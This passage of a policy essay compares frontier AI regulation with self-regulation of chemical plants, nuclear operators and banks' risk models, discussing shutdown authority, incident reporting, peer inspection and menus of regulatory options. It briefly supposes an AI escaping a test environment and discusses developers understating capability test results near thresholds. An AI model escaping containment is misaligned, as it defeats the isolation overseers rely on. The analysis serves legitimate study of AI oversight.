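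### Status in the legislature

None of the November recommendations is law. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes over in January, promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He also welcomed standards and independent verification, but Wiblin noticed that he did not mention the cap on automated research. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said, without endorsing every proposal, that the company was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

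A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it an urgency measure, which applies from the day the governor signs it, but that needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, and they might have to weaken the bill to get it. Becerra could instead call a special session, where a simple majority is enough and a law takes effect about three months after the session ends.

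Companies could also challenge the law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that reporting duties violate free speech, that California is regulating conduct outside its borders, or that an immediate shutdown order denies them due process. The due process argument helps explain why the experts paired the shutdown power with judicial review and a duty to use the least restrictive measure.

Even if a bill passes quickly, there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every frontier developer in depth. State agencies would also have to hire staff to set the standards, license the verifiers and act on their findings. The experts suggest a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but they would spend it on CalCompute, a public computing service, so the legislature would still have to fund the agencies from the state budget.

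## Chemical plants, nuclear operators and control experiments

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether outside direction adds to a company's own safety effort or replaces it. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have been under such direction for decades, and some had to publish figures that let researchers compare firms inside a scheme with firms outside it. Economists have also run experiments on how people react when someone starts to control or fine them.

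### Plans that nobody had to carry out

A 1989 Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to Woburn, where many residents blamed contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Campaigners looked likely to win a ban on a broad range of chemicals, and industry negotiated the planning requirement to avoid one. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the plant doesn't have to carry it out.

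According to CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical reaction*, Massachusetts businesses cut their use of toxic chemicals by 24 per cent and their emissions by 80 per cent under the law, after adjusting for increases in output. But industry officials replied that emissions had fallen by similar amounts in neighbouring states without such a law. If they were right, plants might have made most of these cuts anyway.

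Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, addressed this objection by using plants in other states as a comparison group. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and she had records for just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. She attributed to a law only the difference between the change in releases at plants it covered and the change at comparable plants elsewhere. If releases fell by 50 tons at a covered plant and by 30 tons at comparable plants, she would attribute a 20-ton reduction to the law.

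Plants required to plan reduced their releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less toxic waste. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* puts the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds. Later summaries of Bennear's study suggest that the advantage lasted about six years after a state adopted its law. That would make sense if plants found their cheapest improvements in the first few rounds of planning and gained less from each new plan.

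A flaw in the data could exaggerate such reductions. Plants report their releases only if they handle more than a certain amount of a chemical. Suppose the limit is 10,000 pounds a year, and a plant that uses 10,100 pounds and releases 4,000 cuts its use to 9,900. It stops reporting, so its recorded releases fall by 4,000 pounds, although its actual releases may have fallen by only about 80. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the project that produced Bennear's study, estimates that this effect may explain up to 40 per cent of the decline recorded in Massachusetts. States without planning laws have similar limits, so much of the error should cancel out in Bennear's comparison. The error would matter if planning laws made plants more likely to fall below the limit, which is presumably why she also examined how many chemicals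 each plant reported.

States with planning laws may also have put pressure on polluters in other ways. Still, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a later study of federal and state pollution prevention programmes, found that the programmes reduced releases by 11 to 15 per cent, and that firms responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

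These results fit Coglianese and Lazer's planning model, in which requiring a firm to plan is enough only if the firm benefits from what it finds. Coglianese and Nash summarise a conference where many participants doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make large capital investments. An AI developer required to analyse its test environments might discover that better logs would save its engineers time, and install them without further pressure. If the analysis instead shows that it should delay a profitable model, the developer does not have that incentive to act.

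### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, also let each firm set its own targets, but no law backed it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started it in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries that the public and government distrust. An association that makes demands on its members risks losing them, because a company can get much of the benefit of its lobbying without joining.

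Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. A firm could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

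King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. By 1996, 160 of the firms were members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much each facility would be expected to pollute given its size and line of business, then scored it by how far its actual pollution was above or below that estimate.

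Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect given their reputations, but so were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm.

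King and Lenox also compared the periods before and after 1990. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once the programme began, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the ten years. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the main reasons were public pressure and more efficient production.

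Adverse selection is a scheme's tendency to attract the firms its organizers least want. Suppose a clean company loses $1 million a year because the public distrusts chemical plants, and a dirty one loses $5 million. Membership costs $1 million in paperwork and halves the loss, because outsiders can't tell members apart and give all of them some credit. The dirty company gains $1.5 million by joining, while the clean one would lose $0.5 million. Now suppose an inspector makes members spend $3 million on pollution controls, which the clean company already has. The dirty company would now lose $1.5 million by joining, so it stays out. Membership then becomes a sign of good performance, which gives clean companies more reason to join.

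*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists two more problems. Companies outside a scheme can benefit from the better reputation it brings (free riding), and companies inside it can do less than they promised because nobody can observe their effort (moral hazard). King and Lenox add that membership can serve as a kind of insurance, since after an accident a company can point to the code and say it followed accepted practice.

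The earliest signatories of the 2023 White House AI pledges scored highest when Wang and colleagues checked them, so there is little sign of adverse selection in that group. Moral hazard is the greater danger for AI pledges, because a signatory with a good reputation can still skip a test that nobody will check.

The chemical industry's association replied to the research in 2002 that a new management system had replaced the old codes. From 2003, members had to have their systems certified by outsiders. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already argued that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems and that a three-sided approach involving industry, government and outside groups would work better.

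### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies built a much stricter programme. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the operators in Pennsylvania had never learned of it. By the end of 1979, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to spread such lessons and raise standards at every plant.

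The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the fullest account of the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other companies. The team watches operators at work for days, which reveals habits that no document would show, and INPO then rates the plant.

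A plant manager could ignore a critical report if head office never read it. INPO therefore took its ratings to the chief executives at a private annual meeting, where they saw how their plants compared with everyone else's. An executive with a badly rated plant had to face colleagues who knew that his mistakes could put them out of business. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer belongs to the companies it covers, so they would all help pay for an accident at the worst plant.

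Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company bluntly that its management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that defied its peers knew that they could turn to the commission.

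The safety record improved greatly. An average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and about one a year by the mid-1990s. But INPO covers every commercial reactor in the country so, unlike in Bennear's study, there is no group of similar plants outside the program for comparison. Over the same period, the commission also tightened its rules, and companies learned that an idle reactor loses a lot of money. Rees's interviews and documents make it plausible that INPO contributed to the improvement, but they can't show how much of it was due to INPO.

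Critics object most to the secrecy. INPO promises companies confidentiality because they might otherwise hide their problems from its inspectors. As a result, people who live near a plant cannot read the most candid report on it. A public interest group sued the commission for its copies of INPO reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission keep them confidential, partly because INPO might stop sharing them if they became public.

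Another worry is that the regulator may come to rely on a good industry programme, which would weaken the public authority that the programme depends on. In the early 1980s Congress told the commission to set training requirements for nuclear workers, but the commission issued a policy statement that largely left training to INPO's accreditation scheme. In 1990 an appeals court ruled that the commission had to write binding requirements.

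Peer inspections can also miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Both INPO and the commission had inspected the plant during the years when the damage was developing.

### Which promises companies kept

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when a company's promise to police itself leads to better conduct. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Some facilities that accepted this offer later complied better with the law, while others changed little.

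Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. Inspections are a kind of threat too, but regular ones apply to everyone and let a company show that it is doing well. A company already facing prosecution may make the promise mainly to placate the regulator, and lose interest once the danger has passed.

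Short and Toffel could not assign promises or inspections at random, so the facilities that kept their word may have differed in ways the data did not capture. Their findings still suggest that regulators should look most closely at promises made under pressure and at companies with poor compliance records. OpenAI promised better isolation and monitoring in August 2026, while under pressure from state attorneys general. If AI developers behave like these factories, such a promise is less reliable than one made without that pressure. Poor compliers are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to reform a careless developer through self-regulation, because the companies with the most to improve were the least likely to follow through.

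Other voluntary programmes also seem to have worked mainly when companies had something to fear. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals by a third and then by half. They linked participation and pollution cuts to companies wanting to avoid enforcement, boycotts and new regulation, and found no sign that companies were trying to win over environmentally minded customers. On the Charles River in Boston, officials set a public goal of cleaner water. According to research that Coglianese and Nash report, much of the improvement was due to the inspections and enforcement that followed. Around 300 metal finishing firms joined another EPA programme and reduced their pollution, but many of the reductions came before the programme began.

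### Experiments with control and fines

All these studies measure what firms did, not why. If inspections made a plant manager care less about safety but fear punishment more, the plant's emissions could still fall. Experiments can isolate the effect on motivation, which is what the theory of crowding out is about.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld had Swiss students play a game in pairs. One player, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who started with none. The experimenters doubled whatever the agent gave. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a small minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed the minimum.

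| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift without control | Average gift with control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 18 |
| 20 points | 27 | 25 |

Setting a minimum worked on selfish agents, who gave that amount instead of nothing. But many agents who would have given generously gave less when the principal set a minimum, and overall this left principals worse off. The loss was greatest with the lowest minimum, which got little from selfish agents and still insulted generous ones. Most principals seem to have anticipated this, because a majority in each version of the experiment chose not to set a minimum.

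In another version of the experiment, the experimenters set the minimum themselves, and agents gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. Generous people apparently resented the sign of distrust more than the limit on their choice. A law that covers all large developers is more like the experimenters' minimum than the principal's. A regulator that singles out one company without a clear reason would be more likely to cause resentment.

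Control looks less harmful in later experiments. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times, with 476 participants. Many agents again gave less when controlled, but the loss usually did not outweigh what control gained from selfish agents. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found that control did less damage if it was not aimed at one particular agent, or if it protected something that already belonged to the principal. Both conditions fit safety law quite well, since it applies to a whole class of companies and protects people who never agreed to take the risk.

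The best-known experiment on fines was a field experiment. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four made no change.

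Late collections rose at the six centres over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level. The comparison group showed no such increase. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

The fine may have turned a favour from the teacher into a service that parents could buy. If so, guilt had stopped many of them from coming late until they could pay. But Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known how a centre would respond to repeated lateness, and might have feared that it would refuse to keep their child. They learned from the fine, which was less than 1 per cent of the monthly fee, that the consequences were mild. On this explanation, parents could come late more often without feeling any less guilty about it.

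Both explanations raise a problem for a law with small penalties. A manager who thought that breaking a safety framework would be shameful, or might bring some unknown disaster on the company, can now read in SB 53 that the penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. The experiment did not test a large fine, though, and a fine of 1,000 shekels would surely have made most parents arrive on time.

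### From students and parents to companies

Crowding out could be weaker in a company than in a student in a laboratory. A company has a budget, shareholders and lawyers, and it can replace a manager who reduces safety work out of resentment. An agent in the game could also punish the principal by giving less and lose little by it, whereas a developer that cuts safety work to spite a regulator risks accidents and lawsuits.

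There is also direct evidence from companies. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, studied how American paper mills responded when regulators punished water pollution. Many mills already discharging less than the law allowed cut their pollution further after a fine, even when the fine was for another mill. If outside control mainly replaced a firm's own effort, these mills' discharges should have risen towards the legal limit. A likely reason they didn't is that discharges vary from day to day, so a mill that wants to avoid a violation keeps a safety margin, and wants a wider one when punishment seems more likely.

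AI developers might respond in the same way to a rule with a clear limit and credible enforcement. If an escape from a test environment brought a heavy fine, a careful company would build more protection than it expected to need. A rule that only requires a company to publish a document, such as a framework, gives it no reason to do more than the rule requires, because it can't break the rule by accident.

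Crowding out may still affect the people inside a company. Coglianese and Nash describe research on paper mills that found large differences between managers. "True believers" looked for improvements that no law required, while reluctant compliers did the minimum. A consultant at their conference said that companies that adopt a management system because they want one get better results than those pressured into it. In Britain, facilities with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers more, but had no fewer accidents than similar facilities without them.

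AI safety depends heavily on people who believe in the work, because much of it is looking for dangers that nobody has specified. An engineer who cares about the result will try one more way to get a dangerous answer out of a model after finishing the required tests. If a new rule fills that engineer's week with forms, the company may lose the extra attempt without breaking any law. A rule that gives the engineer the authority to delay a release would instead support the engineer's existing motivation. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger, because the agents and parents in them had no manager who could overrule them.

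### How frontier AI differs

In the programmes that improved conduct, outsiders could find out what firms were doing through published emissions figures, inspections or visits from rival companies' engineers. Firms also expected consequences if they did badly, even when the programme itself imposed none. Massachusetts businesses had narrowly avoided a ban on their chemicals, and the commission backed INPO's oversight of nuclear companies. In its early years, Responsible Care had neither checks on individual members nor a credible sanction, although King and Lenox could assess its performance from public emissions data.

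Frontier AI has fewer firms than any of these industries, which should help in some ways. The heads of five to ten developers could meet in one room, and a serious AI disaster could lead to regulation of all of them. But nuclear companies mostly had regional monopolies when they created INPO, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A Google engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic's staff would learn much more than how they isolate their tests. INPO-style peer inspection would probably need evaluators who don't work for a rival, and even then the companies' lawyers would worry about competition law, which King and Lenox say often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on its members.

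The speed of change in AI is a further difficulty. A reactor stays much the same for decades, so a visit every two years can show whether its operators are improving. An AI developer may release several generations of models between visits. Planning laws seem to have reduced pollution for about six years, a period that would cover nearly the whole history of widely used chatbots. A duty to plan could have a lasting effect in AI if each new model gave engineers new problems to find, or it could become routine long before anyone had measured whether it worked.

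The lack of an agreed measure of harm makes both the rules and the research harder. Stavins and Miller's model, like Coglianese and Lazer's advice, favours planning duties where risk is hard to measure. But the same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether the plans reduce the risk. Bennear could add up pounds of toxic chemicals. A researcher studying AI developers could count the incidents they report, but would face the problem that *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* describes for toxic releases. Closer monitoring may raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

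Even with a good measure, researchers could not do a study like Bennear's on AI developers. She had data on 31,000 plants, most of which stayed in one state and under one set of rules. The few AI developers are all subject to the laws of California, New York and the European Union, so there is no unregulated group to compare them with. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, by Bennear and Coglianese, describes the gains from flexible rules as marginal and sometimes only potential. An improvement of 10 or 15 per cent showed up clearly among thousands of factories, but among five to ten developers it would be almost impossible to tell from chance. Regulators will have to rely more on the kind of evidence Rees collected, by following a few companies closely over several years and checking what their engineers did after each warning.

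## Banks' own risk models under the Basel rules

Large banks in many countries use their own models to calculate how much capital the law requires them to hold. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, much as an AI developer that reports a less dangerous model can apply lighter safeguards. But borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare the banks' forecasts with what happened.

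### The bargain of Basel II

The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, issued its first capital rules in 1988. Banks sorted their assets into a few broad risk groups, with all ordinary company loans in the same group. A bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, whether the borrower was a solid manufacturer or a struggling restaurant chain.

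Under Basel II, which German banks adopted in 2007, the supervisor still set the goal of holding enough capital to absorb losses, but a bank with approved models could estimate the risk of its own loans. The most important estimate was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A fixed formula turned that probability into a capital requirement.

In a simplified example, a bank makes an unsecured loan of €100 million. It needs about €6.1 million of capital if it estimates the probability of default at 0.53 per cent, but about €1.9 million if it estimates 0.06 per cent. If the loan earns €600,000 a year either way, shareholders earn just under 10 per cent on the larger sum and almost 32 per cent on the smaller one. This ignores the interest on the extra money the bank borrows when it holds less capital. But if the bank loses €4 million on the loan, only the larger sum covers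 the loss.

### What happened at German banks

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the central bank's register of large loans to check German banks' forecasts from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, only 45 applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. They moved to model-based capital requirements one portfolio at a time over about five years, because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio. During that time, they reported default probabilities for all their company loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements only in approved portfolios.

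Suppose a machine maker borrows from two of these banks, and only one of them has moved its loan to the new system. Both banks are estimating the same probability of default, because a German company that defaults on one loan normally defaults on all of them. Yet for the same company in the same year, banks reported probabilities 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimate determined how much capital they had to hold.

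Across all the loans, banks predicted average default rates of 1.8 per cent a year in the approved portfolios and 2.6 per cent in the others, but borrowers in the approved portfolios defaulted at a higher rate. Predictions for these loans were too low in every year of the study, while those for the other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The financial crisis can't explain the gap, since it affected both groups.

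The errors were largest for the loans that banks described as safest. For these loans, a small change in the estimate also produces the biggest saving under the formula. The table divides the loans in the approved portfolios into four groups of equal size.

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the bank's estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
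|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 per cent more, if the formula had used actual default rates for these loans.

Recorded forecasts can be too low even if no bank deliberately understates the risk. Suppose three banks honestly put a borrower's risk at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 per cent, and the most optimistic bank wins the business by offering the cheapest loan. The register then contains only the 0.4 per cent forecast. But a bank that believed its optimistic forecast should also have charged less interest. Interest instead averaged 8.8 per cent in the approved portfolios and 7.9 per cent in the others, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were risky. Behn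 and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

The banks' estimates understated 2010 defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. One likely reason is that loan officers left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management. The banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing borrowers, a change that a supervisor would easily have noticed. Behn and colleagues think the banks used the discretion that the rules gave them, and don't accuse them of fraud.

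### Separating strategy from error

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares banks under the same rules, whereas the German study compares two sets of rules. It uses nearly 15,000 large American loans shared by groups of banks, with estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far a bank's estimate was from the group's median. On average, one bank's estimates were 25 per cent below the median and another's were 69 per cent above it.

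Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. Plosser and Santos argue that incompetence would produce errors in both directions, whereas these errors mostly reduced the capital banks were required to hold. To account for some banks being consistently more optimistic than others, they also looked at changes within each bank, and found that its estimates tended to be lower when it had less capital. The pattern was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know little. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks set interest rates using information they left out of their reports.

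Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk most on the safest loans, while Plosser and Santos found that a shortage of capital lowered risk estimates most on the riskiest third. Both groups attribute their result to the shape of the same capital formula. A small change in the estimate saves a lot of capital on a safe loan, but a bank that wants to save a given amount on a risky loan has to change the estimate more. The two studies measure bias differently, so both may be right, but because the formula could explain either pattern, finding one of them adds little support for that explanation.

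Plosser and Santos also compared banks only with one another, so they can't say which estimates were accurate. Some disagreement between banks is honest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine American banks' estimates for the same loans differed widely, but that only a few banks' default estimates were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to the banks' credit models and to their incentives and private information.

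Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied trading, where forecasts can be checked against results every day. A bank reports its value-at-risk, a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A larger daily loss counts as an exception. A bank that takes big risks should report a large value-at-risk, but it shouldn't have more exceptions than a cautious bank. The number of exceptions therefore measures how honest and good the bank's forecasts are, separately from how much risk it chooses to take.

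With 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank should have 0.63 exceptions on average. The 16 banks in the main sample averaged 0.09 a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009. The exceptions were concentrated in banks whose capital had just fallen, which the rise in market volatility doesn't explain. A fall in capital of one standard deviation led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after allowing for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them.

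A bank's model might still happen to fail just when the bank loses capital. To rule this out, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone, and a fifth moves it into the yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank with four exceptions therefore has a strong reason to report cautiously, but that reason weakens after the fifth because the bank already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Their models may have been slightly worse, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

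### Approval, testing and the output floor

These problems arose even though supervisors checked the models first, which is the usual remedy. German supervisors would not approve a model until the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and banks had to validate approved models annually. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors examined them one at a time. Supervisors also didn't see the interest rates that made the forecasts look suspicious.

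Testing forecasts against outcomes takes a lot of data when the outcome is rare. Suppose a bank reports a 0.06 per cent annual default risk for each of its 200 borrowers, but the true risk is 0.53 per cent. If defaults are independent, there is about a 35 per cent chance that nobody defaults in a year. A single default wouldn't prove much either. With 2,000 borrowers, the supervisor should expect about one default a year if the bank is right and about 11 if the true risk is 0.53 per cent, so the bad forecast would be much easier to spot.

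The penalty for a failed trading forecast was also modest. Under the rules that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank's capital requirement was three times its ten-day value-at-risk, rising to four times after ten exceptions in a year. If a bank's true value-at-risk is $400 million, it should hold $1.2 billion of capital, but reporting $300 million lowers its requirement to $900 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it should expect about ten exceptions over the year, after which its requirement rises to $1.2 billion, the same as if it had reported honestly. It faces closer scrutiny, but it has had up to a year with $300 million less capital, when raising more might have been very expensive.

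A bank can also affect the test through what it counts as profit. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that many banks checked their trading models against profits that included fees and commissions. If a bank with a value-at-risk of $50 million loses $52 million on its positions but earns $5 million in fees, it records a loss of $47 million, which does not count as an exception. Banks also have some choice of model, and Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that those with little capital chose less conservative methods for measuring market risk.

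In a common stress test, the supervisor gives every bank the same hypothetical recession and compares the losses. If the supervisor also calculates the losses with its own models, a bank can't reduce them by choosing gentler assumptions, but it can still buy assets that do well in the test. Behn and colleagues similarly doubt that supervisors could have solved the German problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt to whatever model determined their capital requirements.

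The output floor in Basel III, the reforms that followed the crisis, limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets, on which the requirement is based, cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard rules would give. In the simplest case, the standard rules require €8 of capital for every €100 lent, so the floor is €5.80. A bank that estimates all its loans to be very safe would need €5.80 instead of €1.90, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults in Germany implied.

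But the floor applies to the bank as a whole, so the capital required for riskier loans can keep the total above the floor even when estimates for other loans are optimistic. If the bank lends €100 million to a very safe borrower and €100 million to a risky one, its models might produce capital requirements of €1.9 million and €13.5 million, or €15.4 million in total. The floor for the two loans together is €11.6 million, so it has no effect, and the bank keeps the full saving on the first loan even if its risk estimate for that loan is far too low.

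The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and is due to reach the full 72.5 per cent in 2030. The United States is still revising its version of the Basel III rules. According to a law firm's note published by Columbia Law School, the federal banking agencies proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes on 19 March 2026.

### The case for internal models

The floor brings back some of the problem that internal models were meant to solve. When every company loan needs the same capital, a bank has a reason to choose the riskier borrower, who pays more interest. Suppose a bank has €8 million of capital and can lend €100 million to either a safe company or a risky one. The safe loan would earn a profit of €500,000, and the risky loan would earn €900,000 in a normal year. The flat rule makes the risky loan more attractive, although that loan is more likely to wipe out the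 bank's capital.

Crude rules can also misprice a whole class of assets. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low capital charges for mortgage-backed securities led banks to buy enough of them to endanger the financial system. A bank that studies its borrowers should see differences that such rules ignore. The German banks' approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, although the probabilities they produced were too low overall. Banks using them also increased lending most to companies they rated as safe, as the reform intended.

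That is a good argument for letting banks rank their borrowers, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how risky the safest group is. A supervisor could keep each bank's ranking and set the average probability of default for each group from pooled data on all banks. Banks would still have a reason to move borrowers into safer groups, but the supervisor would notice if too many borrowers in a group defaulted.

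Model-based rules also favour firms that can afford the models. German banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 per cent compared with the smaller banks that did not. Behn and colleagues didn't calculate whether the benefits of this extra lending outweighed the harm from a less stable banking system.

### A menu of obligations

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed another way to deal with a firm that knows more than its regulator. In their theory, the regulator offers a menu of contracts and learns about the firm from the one it chooses. Suppose a contractor knows whether a job will cost it $80 million or $120 million, but the government doesn't. The government offers either a fixed price of $100 million or repayment of the contractor's audited costs plus $5 million. A low-cost contractor takes the fixed price and earns $20 million. A high-cost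 one would lose $20 million at that price, so it chooses repayment.

The government doesn't have to trust either contractor to report its costs in advance. But it pays $100 million for work that cost $80 million, and it can't cut the fixed price to $84 million, because the low-cost contractor would then ask for repayment too. Laffont and Tirole call this extra profit an information rent. They also account for hidden effort, since a contractor on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, while one whose costs are repaid has little reason to be efficient.

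In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed letting AI companies choose from a menu of regulatory options. He argues that uniform rules impose costs without revealing which companies are dangerous, and says that legal risk has led companies he works with to drop hiring algorithms that chose better than people did. Under a two-track version of the menu, a company could either open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm it causes even if it wasn't careless.

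To illustrate with invented figures, suppose full transparency costs a safe developer $10 million and a risky one $60 million, because the auditor will make the risky one fix serious problems. A disaster would cause $2 billion of harm, and the chance of one is 1 per cent for the safe developer and 2 per cent for the risky one. Under strict liability, they therefore expect to pay $20 million and $40 million respectively. The safe developer chooses transparency and the risky one chooses liability, so the regulator learns which developer is risky.

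The result depends on the developers being able to pay. If each would go bankrupt after paying $500 million, their expected payments fall to $5 million and $10 million. Both then choose liability, and the regulator learns nothing from their choices. If the auditor is weak and the risky developer can pass the audit for $15 million, both choose the audit, and the risky one gets lighter rules too.

The regulator doesn't need to know which developer is risky, but it does need a reasonable estimate of how much risk the safest and most dangerous developers pose, what each track would cost them, how much harm an accident could do, and how much an auditor would find. The developers also have to know their own risk. A company that wrongly believes its model is harmless will choose the track a safe company would, so a menu does little about risks that developers don't know about. A choice made at the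 start of the year also can't reveal hidden conduct later, such as skipped tests.

Basel II offered banks a menu of sorts, since they could choose between the standard rules and their own models. But a bank needed an expensive risk management system to use its own models, so its choice mostly showed whether it was large. Loans assessed with banks' own models were at least as risky as the others. Sizova has since modelled a different design for trading risk, in which the regulator sets capital requirements and penalties together so that banks do better by reporting truthfully.

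### Capability tests have no stream of defaults

Like banks, AI developers have an incentive to report low risk, because a model below a capability threshold needs fewer safeguards. They also have similar discretion over how they run tests and interpret inconclusive results, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The banking studies suggest looking most closely at results just below a threshold and at companies for which a delay would be most expensive, though they don't prove that developers bias their tests.

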